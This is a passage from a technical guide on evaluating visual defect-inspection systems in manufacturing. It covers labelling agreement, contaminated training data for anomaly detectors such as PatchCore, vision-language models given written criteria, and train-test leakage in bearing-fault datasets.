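The two inspectors agree on 90 of the 100 parts, so pₒ = 0.90. Each rejects 10% of the parts, so by chance they would both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% and both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which gives pₑ = 0.82. Kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44, which counts as moderate agreement on a common scale. It is much lower than 90% because the inspectors agree on only five of the 15 parts in the table that at least one of them rejected.

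Kappa values are hard to compare between batches with different proportions of defective parts. The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8 if each inspector rejected half the parts. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), a study in which people labelled software reviews, found an average agreement of 95% but only a moderate kappa, and recommends always reporting percentage agreement alongside kappa. A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are right, since two inspectors with the same training may make the same mistakes.

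Agreement can be poor even among specialists. In *Microstructure quality control of steels using deep learning*, Durmaz, Potu and colleagues (2023) asked 14 trained metallographers, who examine the structure of metals, to classify 20 microscope images of cut, polished and etched steel by the type of steel and the length of its needle-shaped crystals. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people), was 0.146. Everyday agreement is probably better, because these images were harder than usual: an early version of the researchers' classifier had got 12 of the 20 wrong.

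The reference label for crystal length came from one person, who knew more about the specimen than the 14 metallographers did. The metallographers' most common answer matched the reference for six images and was in a neighbouring class for another eight. The researchers say it is debatable which to trust in those eight cases. Their final classifier matched the reference on 71% of the images, compared with 20–25% for the metallographers. But the classifier learned from labels made in the same way as the reference, so it may have picked up the graders' habits as well as the differences in the steel.

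The steel-type labels are stronger evidence because they came from heat-treatment records. The classifier got the type right for 96% of the full test set, while the metallographers got it right in 64% of their answers on the 20 hard images. These figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest a classifier can sometimes use differences that people find hard to see.

### What wrong labels do

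Random labelling mistakes do less harm in training than consistent ones because they partly cancel out over many images. In *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (2026), giving random labels to 5% of the training data lowered average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, by only 0.006. That dataset was very large, though, and each mistake matters much more when a plant has only 50 images of a defect.

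If an inspector labelling the images always passes fine cracks near an edge, the classifier learns to pass them too. *Performance, Successes and Limitations of Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation of Multiple Defects* (2021) compared networks trained on different experts' labels of microscope images. The networks performed about equally well, but the researchers expect that an expert who always marks a certain ambiguous feature as a defect would transfer this bias to the network. A high score against that expert's labels would not reveal the bias.

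Wrong labels in the test set distort the test result. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 parts, 100 of them faulty, and the inspector who labels it misses 15 of the faulty parts and wrongly rejects 18 of the sound ones. The inspector has then labelled 103 parts as faulty, 18 of which are sound. A perfect classifier would pass those 18, so its measured miss rate would be 18/103, or 17%. A classifier that copied all the inspector's mistakes would have a measured miss rate of zero, although it really missed 15% of faulty parts.

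The distortion is worse when faults are rare. If only 0.5% of parts were faulty and the inspector had the same error rates, the perfect classifier would seem to miss about 82% of faults, because most of the parts labelled faulty would be sound.

Unreliable labels limit what a test can show. If two inspectors disagree on 10% of the parts, a test against one inspector's labels can't establish that a classifier is 99% accurate, and a one-point difference between two classifiers may only reflect which one is closer to that inspector's personal judgment. Plants therefore decide whether to release a system using reference lots, which are sets of parts whose true condition is known.

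Checking labels a second time can find many errors. The remanufacturing team trained a network and looked for labels that conflicted with its output. They reviewed 635 images near the boundary between the classes and changed 106 of the labels, or 17%. This is an efficient way to clean training data, but it is risky for a test set. If people check only the images on which the classifier and the label disagree, every correction in the classifier's favour raises its score, while errors that the classifier and the label share go unnoticed. A fairer check also includes a random sample of the images on which they agree.

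Majority voting is another common remedy, but it works only if most voters can recognize the fault. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a dataset of damage to civil infrastructure, dropped voting because its labellers disagreed about whether a defect was there at all. Instead, experts reviewed the labels in batches and returned any batch with more than 10% errors. Bovo and colleagues had two experts label every image independently. They averaged the outlines that matched, reviewed the others, and excluded from training any marking that remained doubtful.

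### Defects hidden among the sound images

Anomaly detection needs no labelled defects, but it relies on every training image being correctly labelled as sound. PatchCore, for example, describes each small patch of the training images as a list of numbers and stores a selection of these lists. It scores a new patch by its distance from the nearest stored one. If a scratched part is among the training images, the scratch may be stored too, and similar scratches will then get low anomaly scores.

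In *SoftPatch*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) mixed defective images into the training data for 15 product types from MVTec AD, a public benchmark. With 10% contamination, PatchCore's AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.984 when those defective images were left out of the test, and to 0.683 when they were included. The second case is artificial, because a plant never inspects the same photograph twice. But a worn tool or a dirty mould can leave nearly the same mark on hundreds of parts, whereas the defects in MVTec AD are unusually varied. The effect on a production line probably lies between the two results, and closer to the second when defects repeat.

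This difference in test design explains much of the conflict in published results. *IM-IAD* (2023) reports an AUROC of about 0.98 for PatchCore even with 20% contamination. In *AD2*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 0.349 with 10% contamination on VisA, another benchmark. The defects hidden in their training images were also in the test set, so PatchCore matched them to its stored copies and scored them as more normal than sound parts, which pushed the AUROC below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

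Baitieva and colleagues used harder images, mostly of real production defects. When they replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the training images with defective ones, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 0.892 to 0.873, 0.863 and 0.847. The average for another method, SimpleNet, fell from 0.804 to 0.688.

All these shares are high for a normal production line. If 0.5% of parts are faulty and inspectors miss 15% of those, only about seven or eight in every 10,000 parts they pass are faulty. But these probably have the defects that inspectors find hardest to see, which the plant most wants the system to catch. Even a few can affect PatchCore, because it selects patches to cover as much variety as possible and so tends to keep the unusual ones. Contamination can be much higher if a plant collects images during a bad week or without inspecting the parts. Jiang and colleagues found small scratches in many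 of the supposedly sound training images of one product in a third benchmark, BTAD.

To filter out defects hidden in the training images, SoftPatch discards the 15% of patches that look least like their neighbours before storing the rest. With 10% contamination, it kept an AUROC of 0.982 even when the same defects also appeared in the test set. But unusual patches can also come from a rare product variant. *TailedCore* (2025) found that this filter removes most patches of product types with only a few training images. A system using it could therefore raise false alarms on every sound part of a rare type.

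A safer method is to train on some of the images, score the rest, and have an inspector check the highest-scoring ones. The inspector can then remove images of scratched parts and keep those of rare variants.

### When there are too few defects

If 0.5% of parts are faulty, a plant has to inspect 40,000 parts to collect 200 faulty ones, and the rarest kinds of defect may still be missing. Public datasets are also short of faulty examples. *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (Carvalho, Durupt and Grandvalet, 2023) lists one dataset with 52 images showing defects and another with 356.

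One way to get images of defects is to damage sound parts on purpose. The labels are then certain, and the plant can make as many examples as it is willing to spoil parts for, but people tend to make only the defects they can think of. According to Baitieva and colleagues, most recent datasets contain four or five types of defect, while production data may contain more than 20.

High scores on laboratory-made defects do not reliably carry over to real ones. GLASS, a recent anomaly-detection method, had scored above 0.999 on MVTec AD, whose defects were made in a laboratory. In tests by Baitieva and colleagues, it scored 0.955 on real defects in pills, 0.909 on BTAD and 0.792 on VAD, a production dataset with more than 20 defect types. The products also differ between datasets, so the origin of the defects does not fully explain the lower scores. One laboratory-made dataset, which includes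 missing and misplaced components, was harder than some of the real ones, with a best score of 0.843.

Software can also add synthetic defects to images of sound parts. A simple way is to cut a patch from one place and paste it in another, and newer methods use image generators. Training on synthetic defects can help a system find real ones. GLASS, which trains this way, had the best score on the pills of the eight methods tested. DRAEM, which pastes in patterns from a library of textures, did much worse on VAD, with an AUROC of 0.577. With the threshold set to miss 2% of faulty parts, it rejected 98% of the sound ones. PatchCore, which uses no synthetic defects, reached an AUROC of 0.880 on the same data, but its false-alarm rate at the same miss rate was also unusable, at about 84%.

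Synthetic defects seem to work best when the real ones are small marks on a surface. Baitieva and colleagues say it is still difficult to generate convincing images of missing parts or wrong assembly, because the software would need information about how the product should fit together.

Synthetic defects are less useful for testing. DAGM, a popular dataset, consists entirely of computer-generated textures and defects, and Carvalho and colleagues report that one algorithm solves all ten of its classes. At the time of their review, no method had solved KolektorSDD2, which consists of photographs of real products. A team can train on any defects that help, but it should test on real ones. If the test set has to include other defects, the team should report the results for each source separately.

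Selective labelling, or active learning, reduces the work of labelling but not the shortage itself. The classifier scores a large pool of unlabelled images, and people label the ones it is least sure about, on the theory that it will learn the most from these. Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection*, sorting images of logos printed on Philips shavers into good, double and interrupted prints. It saved only 3–4% of the labelling effort, without compromising their quality target.

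The same paper points out that this method also has a serious weakness. If the classifier confidently passes a new kind of defect, nobody is asked to label it, so the classifier goes on passing it and the records show no miss. To find such defects, people also have to label a large random sample of the images the classifier classifies with high confidence. If one in 1,000 confidently passed parts is faulty, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no faulty parts about 37% of the time.

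## Choosing and training the classifier

A plant can build a classifier in three main ways. It can train a network on labelled images of sound and faulty parts (supervised training). It can use anomaly detection, which needs only images of sound parts. Or it can give a written criterion and a few example images to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model trained on both pictures and text. The choice depends mostly on how many faulty examples the plant has, because the three approaches fail in different ways when there are few.

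### Training on labelled faults

A supervised network turns an image into one score per class, with positive scores that add up to 1. During training, the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually −log p, where p is the score of the correct class. An image with p = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and one with p = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

Few plants have enough images to train a large network from scratch, so most start with one pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, which are also useful for finding scratches. Engineers replace the last layer with one that has an output for each of their own classes, then fine-tune the network by continuing to train it on their own images. If they have very few images, they often freeze the pre-trained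 layers and train only the new one, so that fewer weights can fit chance patterns in the small dataset.

When faults are rare, a network can reach a low loss by classifying every image as sound. With 9,950 sound images and 50 faulty ones, multiplying the loss of each faulty image by 199 makes the two classes count equally. Using each faulty image 199 times as often has the same effect on average. With either method, the network may memorize the 50 faulty images. Small random changes, such as rotating or brightening the image, make this less likely, but they must not change the correct label. For example, mirroring a photograph of a right-hand screw thread makes it show a left-hand one.

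Engineers can also drop most of the images of sound parts, but this discards examples of harmless variation and can lead to false alarms. All these remedies raise the fault scores, so the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. If 2% of images with a certain appearance are faulty, a network trained with a weight of 199 on faulty images would ideally give images with that appearance a fault score of about 0.8.

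None of this helps with a kind of defect that is missing from the training images. If the classes are "burr", "dent" and "intact", the three scores for a cracked part must still add up to 1. The crack may look enough like a burr for the system to reject the part, or the part may pass as intact with a high score. Cui, Liu and Lian (2022), in *A Survey on Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Industrial Images*, expect supervised methods to detect more defects in theory because they use more information, but note that training sets rarely cover every defect.

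### Tow hooks and die castings

Small datasets also make it hard to tell which network is best. Canlı and Varıcı (2026), in *Reducing defect rates in smart manufacturing processes*, photographed car tow hooks from a production line. They had 193 images: 62 of intact hooks, 42 of dented threads, 39 of hooks that the metal had not completely filled, 32 of burrs and 18 of dented surfaces. They divided the images in three different ways and trained several networks each time. The reported accuracies correspond to these error counts:

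| Share used for training | Test images | ResNet34 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | Network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 20 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 70% | about 29 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 60% | about 39 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The paper's main result is that ResNet34, a pre-trained network, reached 100% accuracy in the first row. But a classifier that gets 10% of hooks wrong would still classify 20 out of 20 correctly about 12% of the time. In the last row, ResNet34 misclassified five of 13 intact hooks as defective, and the smaller ResNet18 did better. MobileNetV2 got every dented thread wrong in the first test and every one right in the second.

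The researchers also tested ResNet34 by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the images into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. Average accuracy was 98%, which is better evidence than any single row of the table. So the classifier probably works on hooks photographed like these, but the study does not show that ResNet34 is better than the other models, or even that pre-training helped much.

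Mielgo, Bregon and colleagues had a harder task in *A Deep Learning Solution for Quality Control in a Die Casting Process*, the study described earlier that predicts leaks from heat images of the mould. They removed sound parts from the data until these made up 80% of it, which left 312 parts for training, 125 for validation (choosing models and thresholds) and 188 for testing. The ordinary fine-tuned classifiers passed too many leaking parts and would have sent about a third of the sound ones to be melted down.

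The researchers then combined ten pre-trained networks with 17 versions of the images, such as greyscale or a single colour channel. They chose one combination for passing parts and another for rejecting them, each with a strict threshold, and left all other parts undecided. The results on the 188 test parts were:

| Decision | Sound parts | Defective parts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass without a leak test | 30 | 1 |
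| Reject without a leak test | 5 | 5 |
| Undecided, so test as before | about 115 | about 32 |

Picking 31 parts at random would have included about six defective ones. The classifier passed only one, which suggests that the heat images contain useful information about leaks. Rejection worked less well, since half the rejected parts were sound. Its threshold was based on only four defective validation parts that scored above all the sound ones. The plant could send the ten rejected parts to the leak test instead of melting them down. It would then skip 16% of leak tests rather than 22%, but would not destroy any sound parts. One defective part among 31 passed is still a high share when passed parts get no leak test. The share should be lower on the real line, where far fewer than 20% of parts are defective, but one miss is not enough data to estimate it.

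### How PatchCore works

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced the anomaly detection method PatchCore, which is simple enough to follow in full:

1. Shrink and crop a photograph of a sound part to 224 by 224 pixels, and run it through a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The network gets no further training.
2. Read out the values in the network's middle layers. These form a grid of 28 by 28 patches, with a list of numbers (features) describing each patch. The last layers would be less useful because they mostly separate ImageNet's own classes and have lost much of the detail about position.
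3. Average each patch's features with those of its neighbours, so that small shifts of the part matter less.
4. Repeat this for all the sound training images and collect the results in a memory. With 784 patches per image, 250 images give 196,000 lists.
5. Reduce the memory. Keep one patch, then repeatedly add the patch that is farthest from all those already kept, until the memory has shrunk to, say, 1% of its original size.
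6. For a new image, measure the distance from each of its patches to the nearest patch in memory. The largest of these distances is the image's score.

If P is the set of patches in the new image and M is the memory, the score is

s = max over p in P of ( min over m in M of ‖p − m‖ ).

Suppose each patch had only two features, and the memory held (1, 1) and (4, 1). If a new image had patches (1, 2), (4, 1) and (4, 5), their distances to the nearest stored patch would be 1, 0 and 4, so the image's score would be the largest distance, 4. The full method also raises the score if the nearest stored patch is unusual.

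Step 5 works because most defect-free patches look alike. A random 1% sample might contain no patches from a rare but harmless feature, such as a seam that appears on a few parts, and the system would then raise a false alarm at every seam. Choosing the farthest patch each time keeps such patches. In Roth and colleagues' tests, reducing the memory to 1% lowered the AUROC only from 0.991 to 0.990 and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

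PatchCore also needs few images. On a public benchmark with steady lighting, and with its memory reduced to 25%, it reached an average AUROC of 0.841 with one training image of a sound part per product, 0.910 with five, 0.938 with ten and 0.977 with 50. A product whose sound parts vary more than those in the benchmark will need more images.

### Where PatchCore fails

PatchCore measures how unfamiliar a patch is, not how harmful it is. A new supplier's slightly different surface finish, a water drop or a changed date stamp can all score higher than a fine crack. The plant can add images of these harmless variations to the memory, and *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) explores ways to do this using people's feedback, without retraining the network. But each addition lowers the score of any real defect that looks similar, just as a scratched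 part hidden among the training images does.

PatchCore can miss a defect when every piece of a product looks normal but the arrangement is wrong, because it compares each patch with its whole memory of normal patches, regardless of where in the image they came from. If a worker swaps a red and a blue wire, every patch of red wire still matches a stored patch of red wire, and only the patches near the connectors may look unusual. A missing screw is easier to detect if the empty hole looks unlike anything in memory. An older method, PaDiM, compares each patch only with patches from the same position. This can reveal a normal-looking piece in the wrong place, but it requires every part to lie in the same position under the camera.

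Distances between features can mislead too. PatchCore treats all features as equally important and unrelated, although some vary a lot between sound parts and others hardly at all. Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma (2026), in *Mahalanobis PatchCore*, replace the ordinary distance with one that allows for this. If Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the squared distance between patches u and v becomes

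d² = (u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v).

A difference of 2 in a feature that normally varies by 4 then counts for less than a difference of 1 in a feature that normally varies by 0.5. On three commercial datasets of ampoules and vials, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.986. Ordinary PatchCore's score of 0.981 on these products was already much higher than the 0.880 that Baitieva and colleagues measured on their production dataset with more than 20 defect types. A plant therefore can't predict how well the method will work on its own product from results on someone else's.

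### What a high score on MVTec AD means

Most published comparisons of anomaly detectors use MVTec AD, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, such as screws, pills and transistors, and five kinds of surface, such as leather and tiles. It has 3,629 training images, all showing defect-free items, and 1,725 test images, of which 467 show defect-free items and 1,258 show defective ones. The creators made the 73 types of defect by hand and took the photographs under controlled lighting.

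The benchmark now leaves the best methods almost no room to improve. PatchCore reached an AUROC of 0.991 in 2021, or 0.996 with larger images and several networks combined. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, confirmed a score of 0.997 for a newer method that uses one model for all 15 products. The same method scored only 0.634 on MVTec AD 2, a harder successor that includes changes in lighting.

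A near-perfect score on MVTec AD shows that a method can find many kinds of visible, local damage without training on images of defects, provided that the photographs are consistent and the training images are clean. Methods that do badly on this benchmark are unlikely to do well in a factory.

It is much less informative about how many errors a plant should expect. PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, with 19 false alarms (4.1% of the fault-free images) and 23 misses (1.8% of the faulty ones). At these rates, if 0.5% of a plant's parts were faulty, only about 11% of rejected parts would actually be faulty. Even this figure is optimistic, because Roth and colleagues chose the threshold using the test labels, which a plant cannot do for parts it has yet to inspect.

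The test sets for single products are also small, with only about 31 images of sound parts per product. PatchCore had an AUROC of 1.000 on six of the 15 products, but a system that flags 5% of sound parts would raise no false alarms on 31 sound parts about one time in five.

Small differences between the top scores probably mean little. Roth and colleagues found that most of PatchCore's 19 false alarms showed either unusual but sound parts or marks that someone could reasonably have labelled as defects. Many of the misses were defects that PatchCore had located but scored too low. In one case, the software had cropped the defect out of the picture before PatchCore processed it. A plant would learn more from examining such errors on its own parts than from choosing a method that scores 0.997 over one that scores 0.991.

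### Models that take written instructions

Vision-language models could save much of the work of collecting images. The user writes down what counts as a fault, adds one or more example photographs, and asks the model about a new part. The model's weights stay the same for every product.

*Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) tested two recent models of this kind, Jev 1.13.0 and Clef-Flash, which return a probability for each answer the user allows instead of writing text. For each of five inspection tasks, the models received written descriptions of sound and defective parts and two example images of each. The paper compared them with CLIP, an older model that matches images with one another or with text. In the table, CLIP uses 50 example images per class (ten for the pans) and no written descriptions. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate.

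| Task | Test images | Jev | Clef-Flash | CLIP with more examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal pan surfaces | 78 | 0%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 72%, 0% |
| Plastic flow in 3D printing | 200 | 40%, 10% | 42%, 16% | 18%, 39% |
| Textiles | 200 | 7%, 0% | 19%, 13% | 3%, 2% |
| Missing staples on car pipes | 100 | 8%, 4% | 0%, 2% | 68%, 18% |
| Simulated metal microstructure | 450 | 18%, 2% | 25%, 2% | 11%, 2% |

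The results for missing staples are impressive because image matching handles this kind of assembly fault badly. Missing 40% of the 3D-printing faults would be unacceptable on most production lines. CLIP scored only 72% on the pans because its threshold was badly placed; it ranked the images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999.

The method needed more labelled images than the two examples per class. Except for the pans, the researchers used another 48 images per class to improve the written descriptions and 17 to 25 more to adjust the scores. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrote the descriptions after looking at the mistakes. For 3D printing, it replaced "visible manufacturing defect" with details such as broken strands and bulging plastic, which raised Jev's AUROC on those 96 images from 0.59 to 0.78. For the staples, better descriptions raised Clef-Flash's accuracy by 53 percentage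 points, from worse than guessing to 99%. An engineer who knows the product might write a good description on the first attempt, but would still need labelled parts to test it.

General chat models do less well when asked only whether a part is defective. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on MMAD, a benchmark of 8,366 product images in which the model gets one sound part for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 83.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 70.0%, compared with 95.2% for human experts and 86.9% for non-experts. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

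One cause of the errors is low resolution. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) notes that most of these models shrink images to 224 or 336 pixels across. Another cause may be that models do not search an image thoroughly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) is a general test with tasks such as counting regions in a picture. GPT-5.5 solved nine of its 85 tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved three, while people solved 96%.

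Zooming in helps with both problems. Chen and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, pick places to check, examine up to 16 close-ups or wider views, and then reconsider its first answer. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 78.9% overall, and from 86.9% to 91.0% on the MVTec AD images. On those images, the second look caught 38 missed defects and removed 17 false alarms, but added nine false alarms and five misses. PatchCore classified almost 98% of the MVTec AD images correctly, but it used hundreds of defect-free training images per product and a threshold chosen on the test labels.

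Accuracy on MVTec LOCO, the part of the benchmark that includes wrong arrangements of normal parts, was only 69.5% even with zooming. The good results on missing staples came from a different task, in which Megahed and Chen's models were given a description written for that one fault. Qwen3-VL had to work out from a single defect-free example which differences mattered. If a plant knows which assembly mistakes to expect, it is probably better to ask the model about each one separately.

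Similar models can also inspect equipment for maintenance. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) tested AI agents that recognize defects in electrical equipment and grade their severity. The agents graded severity correctly in only 32% to 43% of all cases, but in more than 90% of those where they had recognized the defect correctly. Improving the images or the recognition step would therefore help more than rewriting the grading rules. Such failures can be hard to notice, because a model may write a convincing report about the wrong defect, with a repair code that doesn't exist.

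### A rule for choosing

The time available per part may rule out some options. In Megahed and Chen's tests, CLIP took about 10 to 13 milliseconds per image on most tasks, and a fine-tuned ResNet34 is a much smaller network. Jev and Clef-Flash usually took 170 to 290 milliseconds, and about a second for the pans. PatchCore took 170 milliseconds on older hardware. The vial line described earlier allows 500 milliseconds for 60 image patches, and at that speed PatchCore would need about ten seconds to process them one by one. Faster hardware and processing several images at once would shorten this. Still, a vision-language model that processes a dozen close-ups is realistic only for slow lines, or for the few parts for which a faster classifier gives a low-confidence result.

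If there is time for all three approaches, the choice depends on how many faulty examples the plant has and how often its products change:

| Faulty examples of each important defect | A few stable products | Many products in small batches |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Anomaly detection, keeping the faulty parts for testing | Vision-language model with a written criterion |
| About 20 to 100 | Anomaly detection, with a fine-tuned network as a trial | Vision-language model, using some examples to improve the wording |
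| More than about 100 | Fine-tuned network, plus anomaly detection for new defects | One fine-tuned network for all products, if their defects look alike |

These limits are rough. The tow-hook study had 18 to 42 images of each defect, and its results varied a lot between data splits, but CLIP did well on textiles with 50 examples per class. Easily visible defects need fewer examples, and defects that vary a lot need more.

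The right-hand column differs because anomaly detection needs images of defect-free examples of every product, and a small batch may be finished before the plant has collected them. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review, also identifies avoiding this need as the main advantage of written criteria, but warns that they do not guarantee a model will locate a defect precisely.

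Assembly faults are an exception to the table. The plant can make as many examples as it likes by leaving out a staple or swapping two wires, then correcting the product. It is therefore often practical to train a small supervised classifier for each position, with the classes "correct" and "incorrect", even if the fault has never happened in production.

A plant can cover both familiar and new defects by running a fine-tuned network and an anomaly detector side by side and rejecting any part that either one flags. As with the vial patches, this also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of sound parts, the pair may flag up to 4%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it costs the plant to recheck the flagged parts.

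## Keeping test data separate from training data

Labelled images can simply be split at random into training and test data if they are unrelated, but factory images usually come in related groups. Ten photographs may show the same scratched part, and hundreds of signal images may come from the same bearing. A random split puts images from the same group in both the training and test data. The classifier can then do well in the test by recognizing a part it has already seen, without having learned what a scratch looks like. This is a form of data leakage, a flaw in collecting, preparing or splitting data that makes test results better than performance on new items.

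Images from the same recording can be nearly identical. Rosa and colleagues made images from bearing vibration signals. Each image covers just under a second, but a new one starts every 29 milliseconds, so neighbouring images share 97% of their readings. The researchers kept all the images from each recording on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they had put a random 80% of the images in the training set, about 96% of the test images would have had at least one immediate neighbour in it.

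### Splitting by segment, by condition and by bearing

The best evidence on leakage comes from vibration data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, studied several public collections of bearing recordings. The most widely used comes from Case Western Reserve University in the US, where researchers cut pits into bearings, fitted them to a motor, and recorded each one for about ten seconds at each of four loads. There are three main ways to split such recordings:

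- **By segment.** Engineers cut each recording into pieces and use some for training and others for testing. Both sides contain the same bearing, running at the same load on the same occasion.
- **By operating condition.** They train on recordings made at some loads or speeds and test on recordings made at others. The same bearings still appear on both sides.
- **By physical bearing.** They put everything recorded from one bearing on the same side.

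A split by condition tests the classifier on a load it never trained on, but leaves the same damaged bearings in both the training and test data. Each damaged bearing in the Case Western data has only one type of fault, so the classifier can infer the label from any peculiarity in how that bearing vibrates or how someone mounted it. Recognizing particular damaged bearings is also of little use to a factory, because the maintenance crew will have scrapped them.

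### Changing only the test set

Scores can drop sharply when researchers switch to a stricter split. Rosa and colleagues describe an earlier study by Hendriks and colleagues in which accuracy on the Case Western data fell from 95% with a split by load to 53% with a split by pit size. Each pit size came from a different bearing, so with the second split no damaged bearing appeared in both the training and test data. But changing the split also changed the training data, and the network may have learned less from the new set.

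Vieira and colleagues removed this uncertainty by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. They sorted the Case Western recordings into 12 groups of three, each with one inner-ring, one outer-ring and one ball fault, all with the same pit size and load. They trained a network on one group at a time and tested it on the last fifth of the same recordings, which they had kept out of training. They also tested it on the same bearings at the other three loads, and on bearings with the other two pit sizes.

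They ran similar experiments on data from Paderborn University in Germany and the University of Ottawa in Canada. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the fault types. Each range covers three kinds of input.

| What the test set shares with the training set | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same recordings, but different segments | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same bearings, in another condition | 1.00 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.90–0.94 |
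| No bearings | 0.63–0.64 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.90 |

The averages don't show how much results varied between fault types. One Case Western network, trained on raw signals from the bearings with the smallest pits, had a perfect AUROC for every fault type in the leaked test, which used the same bearings at other loads. On other bearings, its AUROC was 0.948 for inner-ring faults, 0.787 for ball faults and 0.539 for outer-ring faults, the last being little better than guessing.

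The Case Western experiment is an extreme case, because each network learned each fault type from a single bearing. It also included no healthy bearings, so its scores measure only how well the networks told faults apart. The Ottawa data includes recordings of every bearing when healthy, slightly damaged and badly damaged, so a network cannot tell a bearing's condition just by recognizing the bearing. This is probably why testing on the same bearings used for training raised the score by only 0.03 to 0.06.

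The networks in these experiments received the raw vibration signal, its frequency spectrum, or its envelope spectrum, which shows how often knocks repeat. Each of these is a single row of numbers, not an image. Images made from the same recordings carry the same peculiarities of each bearing, so they should cause the same kind of leakage between training and test data, but the size of the effect may differ.

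Leakage can also remain after a careful attempt to remove it. The Case Western data include only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. Rosa and colleagues, who did use signal images, put different damaged bearings in the training and test sets, but both sets contained signals from the same healthy ones. Their average AUROC of 0.911 may therefore be somewhat too high. Vieira and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, trained on one healthy bearing and tested on the other. Their best AUROC on these data was 0.851. The two studies used different models and inputs, so the difference between their results does not measure the effect of the leakage.

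### How common the problem is

Vieira and colleagues also checked 18 papers on bearing faults published in 2025. They picked ten at random from one leading journal and gathered the other eight from elsewhere. Eight papers used a random split, nine split by operating condition, and one did not specify its method. None split the data by bearing. Seventeen of the 18 reported results of 97% or better, and five reported 100%.

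The sample is small and only partly random, but older reviews found similar results. The paper cites one that examined 55 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that only six split their data rigorously. A near-perfect published score on bearing data is therefore weak evidence until the reader checks how the researchers divided the bearings between training and test sets.

### How leakage can pick the wrong model

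An inflated score might seem harmless if it inflated every model equally, since the best model would still come first. Vieira and colleagues used a simulation to show that this can fail. They created 48 imaginary bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples from each. Every sample consists of 51 numbers:

- Three numbers carry information about the fault. They average 1.5 for faulty bearings and 0 for healthy ones.
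- The other 48 identify the bearings. Each belongs to one bearing, averaging 8 for that bearing and 0 for all the others.

Every number also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a new bearing, the identifying numbers are useless, and the best rule is to average the three fault numbers and call the bearing faulty if the result is above 0.75. Averaging three numbers reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold lies 1.3 standard deviations from the average of either class. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the best possible accuracy is

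Φ(1.5 × √3 / 2) ≈ 0.903.

The researchers compared two classifiers. Logistic regression weighs all 51 numbers at once, so it can memorize many bearings. A small decision tree applies at most three yes-or-no checks to each sample, so it has little capacity to memorize them. In tests on fresh samples from the training bearings, accuracy rose above the 90.3% ceiling, and logistic regression looked like the better choice. On new bearings, the decision tree was better whenever training included at least four bearings.

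The simulation strongly favors memorizing, because the identifying numbers are far stronger than the fault numbers. It shows that leakage can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens with real data. In the real recordings, leakage hid important differences. Without leakage, the envelope spectrum gave an AUROC of 0.77 on the Paderborn data and the raw signal gave 0.54. When segments from the same recordings were in both the training and test data, the two scored 1.00 and 0.99, and an engineer would have had little reason to choose the envelope spectrum, which works much better on new bearings.

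### The objection about training variety

The usual objection to strict splits is that they leave less variety for training. A plant with 20 bearings that holds back eight for testing has only 12 for training, so the lower score may partly reflect a worse classifier.

When Rosa and colleagues trained on one-third of the damaged bearings instead of two-thirds, the AUROC fell from 0.911 to 0.798. When they used two-thirds of the bearings but only half of each recording, which made the training set equally small, the AUROC was 0.904. The number of different bearings therefore mattered much more than the number of pictures. Vieira and colleagues found the same trend in all four collections they studied.

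But a lack of variety in the training data cannot explain the gaps in the table, because each comparison uses the same trained network. For example, the same Case Western network scores 1.00 on familiar bearings and 0.63 on unfamiliar ones.

The unfamiliar items may also simply be harder to classify. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), a study of malicious software represented as images, allowed for this by comparing one model's accuracy on test images with and without a near-copy in training, after adjusting for the mix of software families in each set. It also found that adding near-copies to the training set did not raise accuracy towards the inflated score. The drop under a clean split therefore came from losing the copied test images rather than from having fewer training images.

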